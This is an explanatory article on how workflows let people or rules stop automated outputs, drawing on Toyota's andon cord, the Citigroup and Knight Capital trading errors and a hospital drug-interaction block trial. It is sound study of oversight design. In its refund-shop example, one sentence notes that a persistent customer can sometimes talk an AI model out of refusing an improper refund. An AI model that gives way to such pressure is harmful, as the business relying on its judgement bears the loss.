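# How workflows are built so that an automated output can be stopped or declined

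## What a stop in a workflow is, and how to reckon what it catches

A stop is any point in a workflow at which a person, a rule or a second program can hold, refuse or reverse the output of an automated system. Stops are much older than artificial intelligence. Looms had them in the 1890s, and Ford had a cord for stopping a conveyor by 1931. Companies and public bodies now build them around software that places orders, recommends treatment or writes code, because such software can make many mistakes quickly and often gives no sign of them.

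An online shop might let an AI model answer complaints and pay refunds. If a customer who paid £40 for a kettle asks for £4,000 back, the model may refuse. This is called model refusal. It is a tendency of the model itself, and a persistent customer with a good story can sometimes get round it. If the model agrees to the refund, the shop's payment software may still hold the money, because it holds every refund larger than the original purchase until a clerk has looked at it. This hold is part of the workflow, so it works even when the model judges badly, and it would still work if the shop switched to a worse model.

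The hold stops only what its rule covers, so a false claim for £39 goes through. The clerk may also be off sick or have 300 refunds to clear before lunch.

The step at which the clerk decides is a checkpoint. Holding back one refund while the others go out is called declining an output, and switching off the whole refund system is called halting it. Unlike declining, halting requires a safe state, which is a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. A refund system has an easy one because the money stays where it is, but an aircraft in flight has none.

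### The loom and the cord

Toyota, which made looms before it made cars, has used two stops, one mechanical and one human, that together have most of the parts of a stop in a workflow.

A loom passes a crosswise thread, the weft, through a sheet of lengthwise threads, the warp. If a thread breaks and the loom keeps running, it produces damaged cloth. Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor who founded the Toyota group, fitted his power loom of 1896 or 1897 (the company's own pages differ by a year) with a device that stopped the machine when the weft broke or ran out. A 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke, according to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, a chapter of company history. The loom no longer needed constant watching, so one operator could run several. Toyota calls the principle *jidoka*, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch".

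Many faults on an assembly line, such as a seatbelt fitting that hasn't screwed in properly, take a person to see, so Toyota strung a cord above the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description of the process. A worker who notices something wrong pulls the cord or pushes a button, a numbered lamp lights up on a signboard called the *andon*, and a supervisor hurries to that station. Toyota UK explains that at its Burnaston plant the line keeps moving in the meantime, and stops at the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, only if the problem remains unsolved.

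The line keeps running for perhaps 5 to 30 seconds after a worker pulls the cord, according to a handbook by Liker and Meier that Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) summarises. If the team leader (the supervisor who answers the call) helps fix the problem in that time, he or she pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop.

A car with a suspected fault may roll on for half a minute to the fixed position, where all the workers have just finished a job, because stopping in the middle of everyone's task would cause other errors. Restarting is also slow, like a queue of cars when the light turns green. When a segment of the line does stop, small buffers of work between segments, worth about ten minutes at most in total, keep the next segment going for a while.

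All this depends on someone responding when a worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog's account of a visit to Toyota's Takaoka factory in Japan describes about one team leader for every eight workers, with cords pulled almost constantly and the line stopping once. Takehiko Harada, whose book on the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno is the basis of Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?*, warned managers against giving leaders routine production work whenever no lamp was lit. A leader busy at one station can't run to another. In quiet periods, the leader should find out what caused the earlier calls.

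### Two thousand pulls a week, and two

Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, reported for the BBC from Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, where workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. At Ford's brand-new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, they pulled it twice a week. He attributed this to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers".

Management writers have repeated this pair of numbers ever since, but Schifferes gives no source for either. Other counts for Georgetown are far higher. Tierney reports 2,500 pulls a shift in *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* (Detroit News, February 2004), and Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, repeats the plant website's figure of 5,000 a day. Those two figures agree if the plant ran two shifts a day. At 5,000 a day, a five-day week would have 25,000 pulls, more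 than twelve times what the BBC reported. No one gives the number of defects at either plant or adjusts for size. The ratio of a thousand to one is therefore shaky, but the broad contrast probably holds, since every Georgetown count is far above two a week.

Tierney also reports that stoppages at Georgetown totaled 6 to 8 minutes a shift. If a typical stop lasted at least ten seconds, fewer than one pull in fifty stopped the line. Nearly all the pulls were calls for help that somebody answered before the line stopped.

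A lack of equipment doesn't explain why Ford's workers left the cord alone. *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford's River Rouge Plant in 1931* (Baudin, 2013) draws on a 1931 book by Edwin Norwood to show that the plant had a stop rope and a board of signal lamps that year. According to Norwood, any worker was free to stop the conveyor, and management expected workers to do so.

Jeffrey Liker, a University of Michigan engineering professor who has written several books on Toyota, thinks the BBC's explanation is accurate but incomplete. According to his account, added to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) after publication, Ford worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the Dearborn plant opened and created a team leader role to respond when workers pulled the cord. Then Ford's finance department announced that it would compare Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built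 the same trucks without team leaders, and would abolish the role if it didn't prove its value. Old habits on the shop floor, including a seniority system for bidding on jobs, also worked against the approach. Liker believes it would have worked given time, but says he can't prove it.

It is unclear whether things improved afterwards. Former Ford people told Lean Blog for *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) that the culture got better under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. But almost all the Ford practitioners consulted had left between 2003 and 2008, so their accounts of most of that period are secondhand.

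A low number of stops can also be a target. A supervisor at General Motors' Oshawa plant told Tierney that workers used to pull the cord 17 times a day and that the plant was now aiming for six. The number of pulls will fall if there are fewer problems, but also if workers stop looking for them.

### Six questions to ask of any stop

Dearborn had the cord, the lamps and, for a time, the staff, so a list of equipment isn't enough to describe a stop. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar of lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists, defines human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk sufficiently. It argues that a person can do this effectively only with power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Six practical questions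 help determine whether a given workflow meets these conditions.

1. What triggers the stop? It can be a sensor, a fixed rule, another program's score or a person's judgement. Toyota's loom responds to a broken thread, its cord to a worker's suspicion.
2. What happens if nobody answers? This is the default: the output goes ahead, or it waits. Toyota's line has one default before a pull and another after it. If nobody pulls, the car rolls on. If somebody pulls and no team leader turns up, the line stops.
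3. Who may override, and override what? A clerk who refuses a refund that the model approved overrides the automated output. A clerk who releases a refund that the software held overrides the stop. People use the same word for both, and the effects are opposite.
4. How many cases must the checker handle, and how long does each one get? One leader for eight workers is a light load. A checkpoint may cover every output or only a sample.
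5. What follows a stop? Somebody mends the output, sends it back or throws it away. Somebody thanks the person who raised the alarm, or scowls. And somebody looks for the cause, or nobody does.
6. Has anyone tested it?

Two numbers describe how well a checkpoint works: its catch rate, the share of harmful outputs that it stops, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it stops. A log of stops can't supply the catch rate, because it doesn't record what the checkpoint missed. The pull counts from Georgetown, however large, don't include the faults that everyone overlooked. One remedy is a seeded test, in which the organisation slips known bad cases into the normal flow and counts how many the checker finds. The test needs a fair number of cases, because even a checker who finds 45 out of 50, a measured catch rate of 90%, could easily have a true rate anywhere from about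 78% to 97%.

### Blocks, and the people who meet them

Suppose the shop's software warns the clerk that a refund is larger than the purchase. The warning is a soft block if the clerk can dismiss it alone, and a hard block if the clerk has to ask a manager to lift it. Passing the case to the manager is called escalation. A hard block stops more refunds, including more harmless ones, and it fails badly when the rule is wrong and the manager is out. A soft block is less disruptive, but how well it works depends almost entirely on how carefully the clerk reads the warning.

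Two things reduce that care. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. After two hundred honest refunds, a clerk presses the approve button before reading the amount. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves, and it doesn't depend on repetition. A clerk may approve the first refund of the morning with barely a look because the computer has marked it "verified". In both cases the checkpoint is still on the organisation chart, but the clerk is checking less carefully.

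### When a stop is worth its cost

If the harm from an output would be large, stopping it is justified with much less certainty that it is harmful than most people would guess.

Write *p* for the chance that an output is harmful, *H* for the cost of letting a harmful one through, and *D* for the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the output through costs *p* × *H* on average. Stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, because a stop is a waste only when the output was harmless. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

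*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*,

and a little rearranging turns this into

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If *H* and *D* are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *H* is 10 times *D*, the threshold falls to about 9%. If *H* is 100 times *D*, it falls to about 1%, so it makes sense to stop an output that is 98% likely to be fine.

The formula assumes that a justified stop causes no loss and prevents all of the harm. If a stop prevents only half of the harm, *H* should be halved. The formula also treats *D* as fixed, but a good designer can reduce it. Toyota's fixed position can be read as a way to do this. Most pulls take a few seconds of a team leader's time and lose no production, so *D* is tiny and workers can pull on a hunch.

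The formula also helps explain Dearborn, because *D* and *H* needn't fall on the same person. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, points out that a pull has immediate consequences for the worker (a lit lamp with their station's number on it, a supervisor walking over), while a missed defect affects somebody else later. If an irritated supervisor counts as 1 for the worker, and the part of a defect's harm that ever comes back to them counts as a tenth of that, the worker will pull only when more than 91% sure. The company, with *H* at 100 times *D*, would want the pull at 1%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured them at either plant, but they show that the gap between thousands of pulls and a couple doesn't require laziness or ill will on anyone's part.

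### How many of the flags are right

A checkpoint can supply the formula's value for *p* by flagging some outputs and letting the rest through. For example, a system might produce 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and have a checkpoint with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
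| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The check raises 585 flags, and 90 of them, about 15%, are correct. The other 85% are false alarms because there are 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one, so 5% of the harmless outputs is far more than 90% of the harmful ones. Raising the catch rate to 99% would increase the share of correct flags only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would increase it to 48%. The share drops quickly if harm is rarer. With 10 harmful outputs in the 10,000, fewer than 2% of the original check's flags would be correct.

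A check can be well worth having even when 85% of its flags are false alarms. If *H* is 100 times *D*, the loss from doing nothing is 100 × *H*, or 10,000 × *D*. Stopping everything reduces the loss only slightly, to 9,900 × *D*. Stopping only what the check flags reduces it to 1,495 × *D*, made up of 10 × *H* for the misses and 495 × *D* for the false alarms. Stopping every flagged output is better than letting them all through as long as a harmful output does more than 5.5 times as much damage as a false stop.

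In most workflows, though, a flag sends the output to a person, who decides whether to stop it. Reviewing 585 flags at two minutes each takes nineteen and a half hours, and the reviewer spends most of that time learning that flags are usually wrong. If the reviewer ends up approving one in three of the harmful outputs among them, the workflow stops 60 of the original 100. Anyone who tested the program alone would still report a 90% catch rate.

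This reviewer never sees the program's ten misses, so can't catch them. When a person looks only at what a program has flagged, the combined catch rate is the product of the two individual rates, so it can't exceed the lower one. The reviewer's job is to clear false alarms, which is useful, but an organisation is wrong to count the reviewer as a second safeguard against harm.

### Two checks, or one check twice

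A second check can catch what another missed only if it examines every output, or at least those the other let through. Suppose a program and a clerk each examine all the outputs, each catches 80% of the harmful ones, and either can stop an output. Of 100 harmful outputs, the program misses 20. If the clerk still has an 80% chance of catching each of those, the two miss rates multiply. The clerk catches 16, 4 get through, and the pair together catch 96%.

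That figure depends on independence, which here means that the clerk is no worse at the cases the program missed than at any others. If the clerk sees the program's decision first and simply goes along with it, the clerk misses the same 20 cases. The pair then catch 80%, the same as the program alone, while the clerk's salary adds to the cost. If a green tick from the program leads the clerk to skip half of the cases that have one, the clerk finds 8 of the 20 and the pair catch 88%.

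Even if they never see each other's decisions, two reviewers who work from the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same things, and so will two programs that learned from the same examples. Independent checks, however, produce more false alarms. If the program and the clerk each independently stop 5% of harmless outputs, together they stop 9.75%. In the example of 10,000 outputs, that is about 965 needless stops, compared with the 495 that either would make alone.

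An organisation can test whether its two checks are independent by giving both the same 100 seeded cases and counting the cases that both miss. Each check works under its normal conditions, and the clerk sees whatever would normally be on the screen. A count near 4 points to independent checks. A count near 20 means the second check catches almost nothing that the first misses.

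## Citigroup's mistaken share order of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading arm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, even though it had soft blocks, hard blocks, a confirmation box and two teams watching live orders. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened at each control the order reached.

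### From 08:54 to 09:10

A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices worldwide. Buying them would expose Citigroup to a fall in prices, so a trader on its Delta One desk planned to offset part of the risk by selling European shares, starting with $58 million. A spreadsheet tool that could have worked out the mix of shares was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

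PTE had two fields for the size of a basket of shares, one for its dollar value and one for the number of index units. The trader meant to enter $58 million but typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created 349 share orders with a combined value of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the figure. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the outside feed that supplied the price was down, and PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

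At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings and two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the override without scrolling down. Hard blocks still cancelled 58 of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the number of orders left, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion.

The orders went on to CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system, which rejected seven because of missing data or closed markets. It passed the other 284 to an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day, at a pace that follows the usual trading volume. Selling began at 08:56:40. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain stood just over 4% below its previous close. Meanwhile, four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 of the orders.

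At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. It showed a position of minus $800 million, and growing fast, instead of the expected plus $1.075 billion. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
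| Basket as entered | – | – | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
| Turned away by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

(The regulators' figures are rounded, so the last line doesn't quite add up.)

By value, the automatic stops had held back roughly 94% of the basket before the trader cancelled the rest. But some shares had already been sold under 283 of the 284 orders, because the suspensions came only after trading had begun. Sales were limited to $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, largely because the algorithm was spreading them over a whole day. The bank lost $48 million. If the trader had chosen to sell at once, the suspensions would probably have come too late to stop much of the selling.

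### One click for 646 warnings

The two notices count hard blocks differently. The FCA counts two rules in PTE, which rejected any single order above $2 billion or above 200 million shares and stopped 58 orders. The PRA counts the warnings, and reports 65 hard blocks among the 711 alerts. An order that broke both rules would presumably produce two warnings, so seven such orders among the 58 would account for the difference, though neither regulator says this explicitly. CitiSmart later rejected seven orders for unrelated reasons, so the matching number is probably a coincidence.

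The other 646 warnings were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list would have meant going through 40 screens. Most of the soft warnings were for single orders that exceeded either $50 million or 30% of average daily trading volume.

The most important warning, a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million in total, was at the bottom of the list. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the bank's term for the value of a whole basket). The missing index price had disabled both the field that the trader relied on and the warning that should have backed it up. Yet PTE produced a total for the confirmation box a moment later. PTE let the trader dismiss the warning, whereas a more cautious design would hold any basket whose value the software can't calculate.

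Neither notice explains why anyone would click "OK" under a figure of $196 billion, but an earlier incident offers a clue. In November 2020 a trader on the Delta One desk closed a PTE pop-up and sent a basket with price limits that didn't belong on it. The trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had reported a few months earlier that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. The bank therefore had little idea how often its warnings were right, and its traders had reason to think they usually weren't. People who approve the actions of AI coding tools can also fall into the habit of dismissing prompts without checking them.

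Apart from the hard blocks, every check up to that point depended on the trader who had made the mistake. The trader believed the basket was worth $58 million when looking at the value field, the pop-up and the confirmation box, so these were closer to one check than to three.

### The block that New York had

The version of PTE on Citigroup's European desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The FCA calls a limit of this kind the primary control against mistakes in the size of a trade. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had had one since May 2013, but the bank never extended it to Europe. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and it would have cancelled all 349 orders.

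The hard limit on single orders was a poor substitute for one on the whole basket. The basket was thousands of times too large, but its orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed the $2 billion limit. PTE rejected 58 orders without holding the rest. A rule that held the whole basket whenever one order broke a hard limit would also have prevented the sale.

Citigroup in London also had a hard limit that blocked orders above 95% of average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange. The mistaken basket went through CitiSmart, where the limit did not apply. Both regulators said the limit would have stopped every order in the basket if it had covered both routes.

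The PRA also found that the bank tested its controls one system at a time and never ran a test trade through the whole chain. Sending a very large test basket from PTE to a dummy exchange could have revealed the gap.

By 13 May the bank had added both missing blocks and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. Its new limit on baskets is $4 billion, the same as New York's. The whole-basket check is still only a soft block between $100 million and $4 billion, so the new limit would not stop a $58 million basket that a trader entered as $3 billion.

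### The teams that were watching

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders. Its staff were on leave that day, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 08:48 it handed monitoring over to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually handled clients' orders.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts about unusually large orders arrived on the monitoring screen within six seconds. According to the PRA, a person using the screen could see that they all came from one desk and one trader. The person covering didn't escalate them. While the market fell, the Electronic Execution desk answered clients' questions about the fall, called the bank's trading desks and searched newswires for the cause. It learned that the cause was Citigroup only when a senior manager told it, after the trader had cancelled.

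A separate risk team relied on software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders suspended for sending too many messages. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The 284 alerts could not block orders, so the orders went ahead when nobody responded. The same people also failed to respond to suspended orders, but 242 orders stayed on hold because their default was to wait until somebody released them.

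The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined the group's Frankfurt unit €12,975,000. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* reported that the unit had outsourced its monitoring to London, but BaFin held that it was still responsible for the design of its trading system.

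In a statement quoted in Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, Citigroup in Germany said that the matter arose from "an individual error" and that it had strengthened its controls. The PRA agrees that a typing mistake was the immediate cause, but fined Citigroup because the firm's controls should have been designed to deal with such mistakes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

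Citigroup's trader could cancel the order, but Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had no procedure for halting a faulty program that was running on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the last days of July it installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

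Power Peg originally had a stop much like the one on Toyota's loom. A counter added up the shares traded and ended the run when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. When the flagged orders reached the eighth server, it repeatedly sent small orders to the exchanges, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

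Between 08:01 and the market's opening at 09:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

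Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the program kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight could have cut its connection to the exchanges without first diagnosing the fault. It would still have held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want, but it would have stopped accumulating more. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those going in, a check that could have triggered a halt automatically. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

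Citigroup had a smaller runaway order in May 2021, which the PRA describes. Four months earlier, its technology team had switched off some checks in the program that sends orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already made the same checks. Because of a bug, this also switched off the control on duplicate orders. The program eventually sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share, more than a million in all. The bank's risk staff didn't notice, because the control that would have alerted them was off. The exchange discovered the problem at 14:27, and the bank's staff had killed the order by 14:45.

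### What the rules require, and what supervisors found

The Knight case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its 2010 market access rule. The rule applies to the broker whose connection to the exchange carries the order, even when a customer directs the trading. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would breach preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC found Knight's certification inadequate because its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

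The SEC based its criticism of Knight's failure to disconnect on the rule's general duty to manage risk. The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, are more explicit. They require a kill switch that can immediately withdraw all unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys's account of the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. They also require limits on each order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on repeated automatic execution.

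According to the FCA's summary, European rules also require a firm's compliance staff to be in contact with the people who can cancel all unexecuted orders, and allow only a person designated by senior management to authorise the launch or substantial update of a trading system. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so it could not have undone the $1.4 billion in sales that Citigroup had already made, and only a limit that applies before trading can prevent the first sale.

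The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) began a joint review of these pre-trade limits with national regulators in 2024, after the crash that Citigroup's order set off. By July 2025 it had found that most firms had such limits, but that how they set and governed them varied and was "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

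ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed in February. It treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of an order other than where to send it, even if people intervene, as JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains. An order like Citigroup's, which a person typed and an algorithm timed, therefore falls within the rules. The briefing isn't binding, but Deloitte, in *Mind the gaps*, expects it to have a large effect on how national regulators supervise firms.

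In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most understood their obligations, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the trading controls. The FCA required two of the ten to attest formally to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The findings cover whether firms have and maintain controls, but not how often those controls catch errors.

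### The case against tight limits

A tight limit also blocks genuine large orders, and this can be expensive. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from a rival bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to enter matching buy and sell orders at the day's closing price. Each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit per order, so the exchange rejected both.

Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and submitted the larger part before the closing auction ended. They didn't notice the rejected sale until afterwards. The bank had bought two million shares and sold none, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

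That order was also one and a half times the share's average daily volume. The 95% hard limit that Citigroup added in 2022 would presumably stop such an order today.

The threshold from the previous section gives a rough idea of the balance. If a needless block costs $2.7 million and a missed error costs $48 million, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds about 5%. If the fines count as part of the harm, the figure is about 2%. Most needless blocks should cost much less than the one in 2018, where the loss came from mishandling the rejection. A trader who has to ring a manager about an unusually large basket loses a few minutes. (Hospitals face a harder choice, because a needless block on a drug order can hurt a patient.)

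Firms can reduce the drawbacks of blocks in several ways. After 2018 Citigroup changed CitiSmart to check each order against the exchange's limit and avoid breaching it. Firms can also set a low soft limit and a much higher hard limit, and let someone other than the trader lift the hard one. Both British regulators define a hard block as one that an individual trader can't override, which still allows escalation.

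All this depends on who can change the limits, because a hard block is effectively soft if the person it stops can raise the limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup desk changed the maximum size in their own quoting system about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval that the bank's rules required. They didn't know they needed it.

One of CitiSmart's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. The Electronic Execution desk raised this limit to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made large price moves common. That may have been reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change when markets calmed down. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders. The bank restored the 5% limit later that week.

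## Hard and soft blocks on drug orders in hospitals

A hospital doctor typically prescribes by typing an order into software, which compares it with the patient's record. The software checks for allergies, unusual doses, drugs the patient already takes, test results that make a drug risky, such as signs of failing kidneys, and pairs of drugs that interact badly. If it finds a problem, it usually shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss. Here a person produces the order and a program checks it, but the hospital must still choose between soft and hard blocks, as a bank or a shop does.

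A review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts (cited in Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*).

Clinicians are often right to override drug alerts. PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 alerts that clinicians overrode in three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not. A hospital can't tell from its total override rate alone how many overrides were appropriate.

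Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the number of warnings. He says in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that there are millions of possible drug interactions but very few matter clinically, so prescribers who see alerts for all of them get "alert sick". (Citigroup's trader, who had 711 warnings in one box, had a similar reason not to read them.) *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* also reports that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had already had the drug. That may be good judgement, since the patient has presumably come to no harm so far, or it may just be habit.

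### A block that required a phone call

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (often sold as Bactrim) are much more likely to bleed. In a statement from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Strom calls this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing them.

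Strom and his colleagues tested whether a block in the software would work better than the pharmacists' calls. In August 2006 they randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the block or continued calls. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked.

If a clinician in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, a pop-up blocked the order. It displayed instructions to discontinue the antibiotic before ordering warfarin, or to phone the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed. The researchers called the block "nearly" hard because clinicians could override it on the screen by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with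 weak immune systems. Clinicians used this override for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes. In the control group, they applied the same test to orders that would have triggered an alert. Clinicians who encountered the block gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts, or 57.2%. The control group did so in 20 of 148 cases, or 13.5%.

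Clinicians reordered after 43% of alerts with the block and 86% without it, so the block cut the rate by about half. Strom and Schinnar say it made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The block worked best in the first three months and steadily less well after that, though the two groups still differed at the end.

### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board had at first hesitated to approve the trial. It was so sure the block would work that it thought leaving the control group without one might be unethical. It agreed on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects.

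They found four patients whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board decided that these delays were serious enough to end the trial, which stopped on 13 February 2007, about a month early.

Accounts differ on whether the block hurt anyone. Penn Medicine said that none of the four patients was harmed, and the researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. But Strom, in HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, says the intervention "later caused harm". The records support Penn Medicine's account, although going without a needed drug for three days is a risk even when no harm follows.

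Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacy. Patients had previously received both drugs without a call, but under the block, a patient whose doctor forgot to call went without one of them.

Holding a drug order can endanger the patient, whereas a share order can wait without harm until somebody releases it. Someone with a serious infection is in danger without an antibiotic, and a patient may also be in danger if their pills run out while an AI system's prescription renewal is on hold.

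David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, wrote in an editorial published with the trial that the delay in giving the antibiotic was especially worrying because it is the best drug for some serious infections. According to International Business Times, he thought these patients faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination. In the terms of the first section, *D* (the harm from stopping a good order) was larger than *H* (the harm from letting a bad one through). The threshold for stopping an order is then above 50%, or 67% if *D* is twice *H*. The combination might be a mistake in most patients and still be right in one whose infection needs this antibiotic, but apart from the pneumonia exit, the block treated both the same.

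The hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone the doctors. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason, Strom said at the time.

### What 342 alerts can show

The trial is good evidence that a block changes what clinicians do in the next ten minutes, because the difference between 57.2% and 13.5% is far too large to be due to chance. But only 100 of the nearly 2,000 clinicians triggered an alert, or would have, and they were treating 96 patients.

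The study had too few patients, 44 in the control group and 52 in the other, to show whether the block prevented any bleeding. If 10% of the control group bled and the block halved that rate, the researchers would expect about four cases against three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

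The rate of harm is also uncertain. Four patients out of 52 is about 8%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

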